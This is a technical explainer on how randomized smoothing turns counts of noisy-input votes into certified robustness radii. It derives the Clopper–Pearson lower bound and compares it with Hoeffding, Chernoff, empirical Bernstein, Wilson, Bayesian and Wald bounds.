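# Confidence intervals for vote shares in randomized smoothing: how counted votes become certified radii

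## How does a count of votes become a certified radius?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that no small alteration of an input can change a classifier's answer. An operator treats the classifier as a black box, runs it on thousands of randomly perturbed copies of one input, and counts how often it returns each label. From those counts, the operator computes a distance within which the winning label cannot change. (A variant perturbs the training data instead and trains a new model on each perturbed copy.) Because the counts are only a sample of the classifier's behavior under all possible noise, the proof has a small probability of error, which the operator fixes in advance. Computing the distance without exceeding that probability takes only elementary statistics, but there are a few easy ways to get it slightly wrong.

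Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to switch the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the usual case, in which an attacker adds a pattern to a correctly classified photograph and the network returns a different label, though the photograph looks the same to a person. Newer models still have this weakness. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from the same problem, and *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows an attack that makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

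Most defences are empirical. For example, their designers train a network on attacked images and then check that known attacks fail. Stronger attacks have later broken many of these defences. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the label, including perturbations nobody has thought of yet. If a certification method returns no radius, the input may still be safe.

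### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier can be any classifier that takes an input and returns one label, and is usually a neural network. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, independently in every coordinate (for an image, every colour value of every pixel). The label that the base classifier returns for this noisy copy is one vote. A fresh draw of noise may produce a different vote. At a given input, each label has a fixed probability of being the vote that a random draw produces, called its label probability.

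The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest label probability. This label is the top class, A, with probability p_A, and the second most probable label is the runner-up, B, with probability p_B. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. A tiny, well-chosen change to the input can flip the base classifier's answer, but its average behaviour over widely spread noise changes only gradually.

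The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. Sizes here are Euclidean lengths, the square root of the summed squared changes, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a standard 224 × 224 colour image has a total length of about 194. This noise can mask the perturbation, but only if the base classifier still recognises the images, so its designers usually train it on noisy ones. More noise allows larger radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, a smoothed classifier got 67% of images right with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. With σ = 1, however, 12% of images were both classified correctly and certified out to length 3, which is not possible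 with the smaller noise level.

### From label probabilities to a radius

Suppose for the moment that someone hands over two trustworthy numbers: L, which is no greater than p_A, and U, which is no smaller than p_B, with L at least as large as U. The Gaussian theorem of Cohen and colleagues then guarantees that the smoothed classifier returns A for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(U)).

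R is the certified radius. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the matching z. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) about 3.09. Φ⁻¹ rises slowly near 0.5 and steeply near 0 and 1. Raising a probability from 0.500 to 0.501 adds 0.0025 to Φ⁻¹, while raising it from 0.998 to 0.999 adds 0.21. Small errors in estimating p_A therefore change R most when R is largest.

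Radii are convenient to state in units of σ because R is proportional to σ. If σ is 0.5, a radius of 2.33σ is 1.16.

The theorem requires no assumptions about the base classifier, and the proof for two labels shows why. Let B stand for every label other than A, and suppose that p_A is at least L, with L above 1/2. When an attacker moves the input by a perturbation δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. A keeps its majority as long as more than half of the moved cloud lands in the region where the base classifier returns A. We don't know the shape of that region, only that it held at least a fraction L of the original cloud.

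The proof looks for the worst base classifier that still gives A at least a fraction L of the original cloud. This classifier gives B the remaining 1 − L, chosen to cover as much of the moved cloud as possible. B therefore gets the points where the density of the moved cloud divided by the density of the original is highest. Because both clouds are Gaussians of the same width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows exponentially with that distance. The points with the highest ratio are thus all those beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test.) The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with A on the near side of the boundary and B on the far side.

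The rest is a calculation in one dimension. For the near side to hold exactly L of the original cloud, the wall must stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(L) from the input. When the attacker pushes the input straight at the wall by a length ‖δ‖, the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(L) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this stays above 1/2 exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(L). With L = 0.99, a push of one σ brings A down to about 0.91, a push of two σ to 0.63, and a push of 2.33σ to an even split. No other base classifier with the same L can do worse. With more than two labels the argument runs twice, once for the fastest possible fall of A and once for the fastest possible rise of B. The two curves meet after half the distance between Φ⁻¹(L) and Φ⁻¹(U), which explains the factor of one half in the formula.

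Earlier proofs gave smaller radii for the same probabilities. Cohen and colleagues show that R is the largest radius that L and U alone can guarantee. For any perturbation longer than R, they construct a base classifier that fits the same L and U but whose smoothed version changes its answer. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about the base classifier than its label probabilities at one point. For a particular classifier, the true radius can be much larger than R. In their extreme example, a classifier on the number line returns one label everywhere except in a strip around the input. Its smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, so the true radius is infinite, but the certified radius can be made arbitrarily small by the choice of strip. For a linear base classifier with two labels, the certified radius is exactly the distance at which the answer flips.

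### Why the vote share will not do

The theorem needs L and U, but nobody can compute a neural network's label probabilities exactly. An operator can instead collect n votes and calculate the vote share, the fraction that went to A. This fraction is only an estimate of A's probability, so it should not be put straight into the formula.

Suppose p_A is exactly 0.99 and the operator draws 100,000 votes. The count for A follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. It averages 99,000 and typically strays from that by about 31 votes. Roughly half of all runs therefore give a share above 0.99, and so a larger radius than the theorem supports. If the base classifier is linear, every one of those runs produces a false certificate. An error rate of one half is too high for a guarantee, even if each overshoot is small. Moreover, if all the votes go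 to A, the share is 1 and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so a hundred unanimous votes would certify that no perturbation, however large, could change the answer.

The remedy is to replace the vote share with a lower confidence bound, a number computed from the votes that exceeds the true label probability with probability at most α. The operator chooses this failure probability α, which is usually 0.001 in this field and is 0.001 below unless stated otherwise. The bound is one-sided because only a bound that is too high can make the certificate false. A bound that is too low gives a smaller radius, but the certificate is still true.

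The word "probability" in that definition refers to the sampling. The true p_A is fixed, while the votes, and therefore the bound, vary from run to run. If the experiment were repeated many times on the same input, the bound would be at or below p_A in at least 99.9% of the repetitions. This long-run frequency is the method's coverage. The coverage of any interval is the probability, over repeated sampling, that it contains the true value, and a lower bound corresponds to the interval from the bound up to 1.

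Once a particular bound has been computed, it either lies below p_A or does not, so 99.9% coverage does not mean that it has a 99.9% chance of doing so. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists that reading among the most common misinterpretations of confidence intervals. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, following the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the confidence level no meaning beyond the behaviour of the procedure over many samples. This restriction is less awkward for certification than for a scientist with a single dataset, because someone who certifies thousands of inputs repeats the procedure and has good reason to limit the rate of false certificates.

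### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues put these pieces together in a procedure named CERTIFY. For one input it runs as follows, with the settings of their main experiments:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and take the label with the most votes as the guess for A.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute from this count a lower confidence bound L on the label's probability.
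4. If L is at most 1/2, abstain, which means returning neither a label nor a radius. Otherwise return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L).

For step 3 they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard one in this field, which comes from inverting exact binomial tests.

The radius in step 4 is simpler than the one in the theorem because CERTIFY does not estimate the runner-up's probability. If A has probability at least L, all other labels together have at most 1 − L, so 1 − L is a safe value for U. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − L) equals −Φ⁻¹(L), and the general formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(L). This radius is smaller than it could be when the remaining votes scatter over many labels. The authors accepted the loss because they had observed that the remaining votes tend to go to a single label. The threshold of 1/2 follows from the same simplification, since the radius is zero at L = 1/2.

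Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to A. The raw share of 0.99 would give a radius of 2.33σ. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.9890, and Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 2.29σ. Using the bound instead of the raw share reduces the radius by 0.04σ, or less than 2%, and lowers the chance of a false certificate from about one half, in the linear case, to at most one in a thousand.

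With probability at least 1 − α over the random votes, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a label that the smoothed classifier gives everywhere within the returned radius. This follows because, with probability at least 1 − α, the bound L does not exceed the true probability of the guessed label. When that holds and L is above 1/2, the Gaussian theorem applies. The theorem adds no further chance of error, because only the vote count is random.

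The proof holds even if the guess in step 1 is wrong. Any label other than the true top class has probability at most 1/2, so its lower bound exceeds 1/2 with probability at most α. A wrong guess therefore almost always leads to abstention. This makes 100 votes enough for the guess, and the number needs no separate statistical justification. When A and B have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, 100 votes favour the wrong label in roughly one run in six, but even a correct guess could give a radius of at most 0.13σ. When p_A is 0.99, a wrong guess almost never happens.

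### Why the guess needs its own votes

The procedure uses the first 100 votes only to choose a label, then estimates that label's share from a separate 100,000 votes. The larger set would identify the leader far more reliably, but a label can lead a count partly by luck, so using the same votes for both jobs would tend to overstate its share.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, illustrate it with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans before the 2016 presidential caucus, in which Donald Trump led Ted Cruz by 276 votes to 214. Given that Trump leads, the poll more likely than not overstates his support. If Cruz had led, the pollsters would have asked whether Cruz was really ahead, so any test has to account for the fact that the question depends on the data.

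Choosing a label from the same votes used to test it can double the error probability, as happens when two labels are almost tied. Suppose p_A is slightly above 1/2, p_B is slightly below, and the base classifier is linear, so that the true radius is practically zero and any substantial certificate is false. With 100,000 votes, a label's Clopper–Pearson lower bound rises above 1/2 once it has about 50,490 votes. Each label has a probability of about 0.001 of reaching that count by chance. An operator who fixes the label beforehand runs only one of these two risks. An operator who tests whichever label is ahead runs both, because a label that reaches the count by chance is also the one tested. The error probability is then about 0.002, or 2α, while the stated error probability is still α.

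The doubling is a worst case. When A is far ahead, B never leads the count, so the choice of label does not depend on sampling luck and the true error stays near α. But the guarantee must also hold for nearly tied inputs, and the operator does not know in advance which those are. Choosing the label with a separate set of votes avoids the doubling and uses a tenth of a percent of the sampling budget. The votes in step 2 are then independent of the choice of label, so their count follows an ordinary binomial distribution and a one-sided bound at the full α is valid.

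Another repair is to keep a single set of votes and test more strictly. Hung and Fithian point out that with two candidates, a one-tailed test of the leader is too liberal and a two-tailed test is right, because the second tail accounts for the possibility that the other candidate might have led. More surprisingly, they show that the two-tailed test of leader against runner-up needs no further correction however many candidates there are. Cohen and colleagues use this test in a companion procedure, PREDICT, which returns the smoothed classifier's label without a radius. PREDICT can run on very few votes, although it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 votes per image, compared with 1% with 10,000. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) later showed that three-way ties can push the test's error rate above its nominal level among the cases where a given candidate wins.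 This does not affect CERTIFY's radii, because CERTIFY does not rely on that test.

### The recipe in current use

The procedure has barely changed in seven years. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, apply it to perceptual hashes, the image fingerprints that online platforms use to recognise re-uploads of known pictures. The two labels are "match" and "no match", and the system draws 100 votes to pick one and 5,000 independent votes to bound its probability. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) follows the same steps with only 20 and 200 votes. Zargarbashi and colleagues split 2,000 votes into 50 for picking the label and 1,950 for bounding its probability.

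*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses 100 and 10,000 to recertify a released model and reports an error in that model's published code. The code dropped low-confidence predictions before counting, then divided by the number of votes that remained. This gives a valid bound on A's probability among the retained votes, but the theorem's p_A is a probability over all draws of noise. Using the bound for p_A can therefore overstate the radius.

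The main complaint in current papers is the computing time. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) describe the small pilot sample and the large second sample as typical practice. They measured how long 100,000 votes take on a data-centre GPU and found 9.8 seconds for each small image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark and 123.5 seconds for each ImageNet image. Nearly all of that time goes into running the base classifier, and almost none into computing the bound from the finished count, so a sharper bound is among the improvements that need the least extra computation.

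## How does the Clopper–Pearson bound work, and how exact is it?

The third step of CERTIFY turns a count, k votes out of n for the guessed label, into a lower confidence bound L on that label's probability p. The rule for computing L comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, which used the number of individuals with some characteristic in a random sample of n to set limits on the proportion in the whole population. The paper included charts for reading off the limits or planning the size of a sample. Software now computes the limits by the same rule.

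### Testing every candidate value

For each candidate value of p between 0 and 1, the operator computes the probability of a count of k or more if that candidate were the true value. If this probability is α or less, the operator rejects the candidate as too low to account for the votes. L is the lower end of the range that remains. Statisticians call this procedure inverting a test.

In the earlier example, the top class received 99,000 votes out of 100,000, and α was 0.001. If p were 0.9880, the probability of at least 99,000 votes would be far below one in a million, so that candidate is ruled out. At 0.9889 the probability is about 0.0004, which is still below α. At 0.9890 it is about 0.0011, so that candidate is not ruled out. The probability equals α when p is about 0.98899, which is the lower bound L.

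A thought experiment shows why there is only one changeover. Draw n random numbers, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and count a vote for A whenever a number falls below p. Each vote then goes to A with probability p, as it should, and raising p can only add votes. The probability of k or more votes therefore rises steadily with p, and L is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summed over j from k to n,

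where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of n.

Nobody needs to add up thousands of terms to solve this. In the same thought experiment, at least k of the numbers fall below p exactly when the k-th smallest of them does. The k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters k and n − k + 1. Hence

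L = Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1),

the point below which that beta distribution has probability α. Any statistics library can compute it.

L can be calculated without a statistics library in two cases. If k = 0, no candidate value of p is too low, so L = 0. If all n votes agree, the sum has the single term pⁿ, so L = α^(1/n). For example, 100 unanimous votes at α = 0.001 give L = 0.933 and a radius of 1.50σ, whereas using the raw vote share would give an infinite radius.

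For the counts in between, Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, derives an approximation that shows what the bound is made of. Write s for the vote share k/n and z for Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which is 3.09 when α is 0.001. Then

L ≈ s − z·√(s(1 − s)/n) + [(1 − 2s)z² − (1 + s)]/(3n).

The square-root term is the ordinary margin of error. The last term is a correction that shrinks much faster than the margin as the number of votes grows. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the margin is 0.00097 and the correction is −0.00004, which again gives 0.98899. The approximation is good for about 40 votes or more, unless the share is very close to 0 or 1.

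### Why the bound keeps its promise

The lower bound L exceeds the true p with probability at most α. L can exceed p only if the operator has ruled out p, which happens only when the count is so high that, under p, a count at least that high has probability α or less. Let c be the smallest such count. The operator then rules out p exactly when the label gets c or more votes, which has probability at most α by the choice of c. If no count from 0 to n meets this condition, L never exceeds p.

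The bound is called "exact" because this argument uses no approximations and holds for any n. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026), which extends the Clopper–Pearson interval to averages of quantities that take more than two values, defines exact as coverage guaranteed for every sample size, not only in the limit. Under this definition, the coverage need not equal 1 − α.

### What it assumes

The proof needs the count to follow a binomial distribution with the stated n and a single p. For most data this would be an idealisation, but Thulin points out that the binomial is unusual, because an analyst can often be sure that it describes the data accurately. An operator of CERTIFY is in an especially good position, since the operator generates the randomness. Three things make the count binomial:

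- Every vote comes from a fresh, independent draw of noise around the same input, with the same σ.
- The operator fixes n before looking at any of the votes.
- The operator fixes the label before the count begins.

The bound requires independent votes. Suppose a programming error makes every batch reuse the same 1,000 noise patterns. If all 100,000 votes agree, the formula gives L = 0.99993, but only 1,000 of those votes are independent, and they support a lower bound of no more than 0.9931.

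Nothing on the list concerns the network, which affects the count only through p. The Gaussian theorem of Cohen and colleagues even allows a random base classifier, and the count stays binomial as long as it makes new random choices for each vote.

The requirement that all votes share a single p is less strict than it looks, but the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound can fail without it. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, studied bounds on the average probability of independent trials whose probabilities differ, and they list several papers that wrongly treat the one-sided bound as valid there. With two votes and α = 0.05, if one vote has a probability of 0.0506 of going to A and the other has none, the average is 0.0253, just under the lower bound that a single vote for A produces. A single vote for A occurs 5.06% of the time, so the bound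 exceeds the true average slightly more often than the permitted 5%.

This failure is harmless for certification. Mattner and Tasto prove that, for any α up to 1/4, the bound fails only when the label has exactly one vote, and CERTIFY abstains on such a count anyway. With two or more votes, the bound is also valid for the average probability and is the best possible. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives a shorter derivation of the same correction, which sets the bound to α/n when the label has one vote out of n. An operator could therefore divide the noise distribution into n equally likely regions and draw one sample from each. The votes would have different probabilities, but their average would be p_A, and the usual bound would still hold.

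### Why "exact" means "at least"

With n votes there are n + 1 possible counts, so L can take only n + 1 values. Because the true p can lie anywhere between these values, coverage cannot be exactly 1 − α for every p. Voráček (2024) shows this with two votes and α = 0.05 in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. L is 0 if the class receives no votes, 1 − √0.95 ≈ 0.025 if it receives one, and √0.05 ≈ 0.224 if it receives both. Coverage depends on p as follows.

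| True p | Counts that give a bound above p | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| just below 0.025 | 1 and 2 | 95% |
| just above 0.025 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 99% |
| just below 0.224 | 2 | 95% |
| above 0.224 | none | 100% |

As p rises, coverage falls towards 95%, jumps up when p passes one of the possible bounds, and then falls again. When p is above 0.224, no count can produce a false bound, so an operator who was willing to be wrong 5% of the time gets a bound that is lower than that error rate required.

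The jumps in coverage shrink as the number of votes n grows, but coverage is still 100% for every p above α^(1/n), the bound for a unanimous count. Voráček plots the coverage for 100 votes and α = 0.001, where this range begins at about 0.93. With the same α and 100,000 votes, it begins at 0.99993.

How much of the error budget goes unused therefore depends on how close p is to 1. With 100,000 votes and p near 0.99, the bound is false with probability between about 0.0009 and 0.001, so almost the whole budget is used. At p = 0.9999, the bound is too high only when at most one vote goes to another class, which happens with probability about 0.0005, half of α. Above p = 0.99993, the bound is never too high, so the whole budget goes unused. The unused share is therefore largest for inputs with nearly unanimous votes, where small changes in L change the radius most.

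Thulin compares the one-sided exact bound with three good approximate ones and finds that the exact bound lies farther from p by about 1/(2n) on average. With 100,000 votes this is 0.000005, which changes the radius by about 0.0002σ when p is 0.99. He also notes a close relation to Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analyst who starts with all values of p equally likely and discards one vote for A would compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. At most counts, the guarantee therefore lowers the bound by about as much as discarding one vote would.

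Many statisticians still consider the Clopper–Pearson bound too conservative. Thulin reports that they prefer coverage of 1 − α on average over p to coverage of 1 − α at every p. They also argue that approximate methods tend to have their worst coverage when p is close to 0 or 1, values of interest in few studies. That argument is weak for certification, because large radii require p close to 1 and an attacker can choose the inputs on which a method does worst.

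### In what sense it is the best bound

The Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative, but it is the highest at every count among fixed rules that are valid for every p and never lower the bound when the label gains a vote. This property is called Buehler optimality, and Bancal and Sekatski note that the Clopper–Pearson bound has it when all votes have the same probability.

To see why, suppose another rule gives the bound y when the count is k. Its bounds never fall as votes are added, so every count of k or more gives a bound of at least y. If the true p is below y, all of those counts give a bound that is too high, so their total probability must be at most α. L is defined as the value of p at which the probability of k or more votes reaches α, so y cannot be above L.

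Dropping the requirement about added votes does not help much, because another bound could then be higher at some counts only by being lower at others. To waste less of α without this trade-off, the operator has to add a random number of their own to the calculation, as randomized intervals do.

The Clopper–Pearson interval has a poorer reputation in general statistics, mostly because of its two-sided form. Thulin notes that shorter exact two-sided intervals exist, though each has some odd property. For example, one method's 90% interval can extend beyond its 95% interval for the same data. CERTIFY needs only a lower bound, so these alternatives would not improve it.

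### How it entered randomized smoothing

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) presented the first certified defence based on random noise, but used Clopper–Pearson only in an appendix. It mostly worked with the network's scores, which are numbers between 0 and 1 for each label, and averaged them over the noisy copies. Clopper–Pearson does not apply to such scores because it needs yes-or-no outcomes, so the paper bounded the averages with general inequalities for quantities in a fixed range. It also used a union bound, splitting the failure probability among the labels so that all the bounds would hold simultaneously.

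In the appendix, the authors replaced the scores with votes, giving 1 to the highest-scoring label and 0 to the rest. More images then received certificates of a given size. They attribute this to the tighter Clopper–Pearson interval and to the votes, which push the labels' averages further apart. However, the version with votes was slightly less accurate against actual attacks.

Following Lecuyer and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues chose the Clopper–Pearson bound for CERTIFY. Their lower-bound function passes 2α instead of α to a statistics library, which is easy to misread as a mistake. The function doubles α because the library returns a two-sided interval. As *Exact Confidence Bounds in Discrete Models* (2021) describes, Clopper and Pearson built that interval from a lower and an upper bound, each with half of the failure probability. Passing 2α therefore gives a lower bound that fails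 with probability at most α, instead of the α/2 that passing α would give. The code discards the upper bound.

If the library function returns a two-sided interval, forgetting to double α still gives a valid certificate, but the radius is slightly too small. It shrinks by about 0.002σ for 99,000 votes out of 100,000, and by about 0.02σ when all the votes agree. Doubling α when the function already returns a one-sided bound is worse, because it doubles the permitted rate of false certificates and the error is not apparent from the slightly larger radii. Computing Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1) directly avoids both mistakes, provided that the code sets L to 0 when k is 0, where the beta distribution is undefined.

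## How much does the radius change under other interval methods, and which are safe?

Once negative bounds are set to 0, none of the methods below lowers its bound when the label gains a vote. The Clopper–Pearson bound is optimal among such methods, so any method that gives a larger radius for some count must exceed the permitted failure rate for some true probability. A method that gives a smaller radius reduces the certified distance with no benefit for vote counts. The other methods still matter because published certificates use several of them and some apply to data that Clopper–Pearson cannot handle.

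In the formulas, k is the number of votes out of n for the guessed label, s is the vote share k/n, ln is the natural logarithm, and L is again the lower confidence bound.

### Three inequalities that hold for any number of votes

Hoeffding's inequality gives

L = s − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

With 100,000 votes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound 0.0059 below the observed share, whatever that share is. The inequality requires independent draws with values between 0 and 1, and its guarantee holds for any number of votes.

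The proof in Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, shows where the inequality loses precision. It multiplies the count's excess over its expected value by a positive number λ and raises e to the result. Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds t times its mean with probability at most 1/t, then limits the chance of a large excess. Because the draws are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of one factor per draw. The proof replaces each factor with an upper bound that corresponds to a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, and then chooses the λ that gives the tightest bound.

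The Chernoff bound in relative-entropy form follows the same route but keeps the exact factor for a yes-or-no vote. If the true probability is p, a vote share of s or more, with s above p, has probability at most e^(−n·kl(s‖p)), where

kl(s‖p) = s·ln(s/p) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero when p equals s and grows as p moves away from s. L is the smallest p for which kl(s‖p) is at most ln(1/α)/n, and it can be found by bisection. The bound holds under the same conditions as Hoeffding's. Replacing kl(s‖p) with 2(s − p)² gives Hoeffding's formula, and since kl(s‖p) is always at least 2(s − p)², the Chernoff bound is never lower than Hoeffding's. Seldin notes that using the binomial distribution directly, as Clopper–Pearson does, improves on the Chernoff bound only slightly.

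The empirical Bernstein bound takes account of how much the observed values vary. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from Bennett's inequality, whose margin is √(2v·ln(1/α)/n) + ln(1/α)/(3n), where v is the true variance of one draw. Nobody knows v, so they prove a second inequality that limits the true standard deviation in terms of the sample's. A union bound over the two inequalities gives

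L = m − √(2V·ln(2/α)/n) − 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where m is the sample average and V the sample variance. For votes, m is the share s, and V is s(1 − s) times n/(n − 1). The guarantee holds for any two or more independent values between 0 and 1. The price of not knowing the variance is the 2 inside the logarithms and a last term about seven times as large as Bennett's.

### Bounds that rest on an approximation or a prior

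The Wald bound, the one in most introductory textbooks, treats the vote share as normally distributed and estimates its variance from the same votes:

L = s − z·√(s(1 − s)/n),

with z = 3.09 for α = 0.001. Its coverage approaches 1 − α as n grows with p held fixed, but no particular n guarantees it. Thulin calls its coverage particularly erratic and advises against general use.

Wilson's bound also uses the normal curve, but it tests each candidate p with the variance that p itself would produce, p(1 − p)/n. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

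L = [k + z²/2 − z·√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)]/(n + z²).

Statisticians often recommend the two-sided version of this interval.

A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible values of p that the analyst assumes before seeing any votes. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the votes turn it into another beta distribution, and the bound is

L = Beta⁻¹(α; k + a, n − k + b).

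The uniform prior has a = b = 1 and treats all values of p as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 1/2 and puts more weight near 0 and 1. Given the prior and the votes, p lies below L with probability α. The failure rate is therefore α on average over values of p drawn from the prior, but it can exceed α at some values of p, and a certificate needs it to be at most α at every value.

### The radii side by side

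The table gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(L), in units of σ, for 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. The second column shows whether the bound's failure probability is at most α for every n and p.

| Method | Guaranteed? | All votes agree | 99,990 votes | 99,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | yes | 3.81 | 3.49 | 2.29 |
| Chernoff | yes | 3.81 | 3.46 | 2.28 |
| Empirical Bernstein | yes | 3.57 | 3.35 | 2.28 |
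| Hoeffding | yes | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.15 |
| Wilson | no | 3.73 | 3.47 | 2.29 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | no | 3.81 | 3.49 | 2.29 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | no | 3.87 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Wald | no | infinite | 3.54 | 2.29 |

At 99,000 votes the choice hardly matters, unless the operator picks Hoeffding. At unanimity, Hoeffding costs 1.29σ, a third of the radius.

Hoeffding's bound is loose for large shares because its proof allows for a variance of 1/4 throughout. The variance of a single vote is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 1/2, but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99 and 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. When a label wins nearly every vote, its share varies little between samples, so a good bound can be very close to the observed share. The Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.0010 below the share at 99,000 votes and 0.00007 below it at unanimity, while Hoeffding's is 0.0059 below in both cases. Hoeffding's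 excess margin is largest for shares near 1, where Φ⁻¹ is steepest and a given error reduces the radius most. Voráček describes two regimes for the width of a good interval. It is proportional to √(p(1 − p)·ln(1/α)/n) while the expected number of dissenting votes is large, and to ln(1/α)/n once only a few are expected. Hoeffding's margin shrinks like 1/√n in both regimes.

The Chernoff bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound when the votes are unanimous, because kl(1‖p) is then ln(1/p) and the Chernoff limit e^(−n·kl) equals pⁿ, the true probability of a unanimous count. When the votes are not unanimous, the Chernoff bound is a little lower. For large counts its margin is about √(2·ln(1/α)) = 3.72 standard errors, a fifth wider than the 3.09 required under the normal approximation. At 99,000 votes the wider margin reduces the radius by less than 0.01σ, so an operator without a beta-quantile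 function could use the Chernoff bound instead.

Empirical Bernstein adapts to the variance, but it widens the margin to allow for error in estimating it. Votes don't need this separate estimate because p determines their variance. When the votes are unanimous, the sample variance is zero and the whole margin comes from the last term of the formula, which is 2.6 times the Clopper–Pearson margin.

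### How often do the unguaranteed bounds fail?

The Jeffreys radius at unanimity is 3.87σ, which is larger than the Clopper–Pearson radius, so the Jeffreys bound must fail too often at some p. One such p is just below 1 − 5.41/n, the approximate Jeffreys bound when all n votes agree. At that p, the votes are unanimous with probability about (1 − 5.41/n)ⁿ, or about e^(−5.41) = 0.0045, and every unanimous count gives a bound above p. The failure rate is therefore about 4.5 times α. The Clopper–Pearson bound at unanimity is about 1 − 6.91/n, and the same calculation gives a failure rate of about e^(−6.91) = 0.001, which equals α.

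Taking more votes moves the trouble spot closer to 1 but leaves the failure rate there at 0.0045. Around 99,000 votes, the Jeffreys bound's failure rate exceeds its allowance by only about 5%. Thulin reports that the one-sided version has favourable coverage in general, but the radii are largest at the trouble spot.

The uniform prior is much closer to safe. Its bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound with one extra vote for the label. With 100,000 votes and p of at least 1/2, the failure rate is never more than about 1% above α, but with 100 votes it can be a third above α when p is near 1/2. The increase in radius is too small to show at the table's two decimals, so there is no reason to give up the guarantee for it.

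The Wald interval is the worst of the four. It estimates the variance from the votes, so a run that overestimates the share also underestimates the uncertainty. With 100,000 votes, its failure probability is about 0.0014 when p is 0.99 and about 0.010, ten times the allowance, when p is 0.9999. When p is 0.99999, 37% of runs are unanimous, and each gives an infinite radius.

The normal approximation can still be useful for planning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it, together with a simple approximation of Φ⁻¹, to predict how the average radius certified with Clopper–Pearson changes with the number of votes. An error in this prediction leads to drawing too many or too few votes, but it does not produce a false certificate.

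### Wilson on the side that matters

Wilson's good reputation comes mainly from two-sided intervals, typically at 95% confidence. Certification instead uses only the lower end, with α = 0.001. A two-sided interval can look accurate even when one end fails too often, because the other end fails too rarely. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) notes that good one-sided intervals can be harder to construct because the distribution of the vote share is skewed.

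For labels with few votes, the skew makes Wilson's lower bound unsafe. A single vote out of 100,000 gives a bound of about 0.0000009. If the true p is just below that, the label gets at least one vote 8.4% of the time, so the bound fails 84 times as often as α allows. CERTIFY abstains on such counts, so this failure never affects a certificate.

For labels with many votes, the skew makes Wilson's lower bound less likely to fail. The bound fails only when the count is too high, and when p is near 1, the count can fall far below its average but rise only slightly above it. At unanimity, the bound is about 1 − 9.55/n. If p is just below that, a unanimous vote would make the bound fail, but the probability of one is about e^(−9.55), or 0.00007, which is far less than α.

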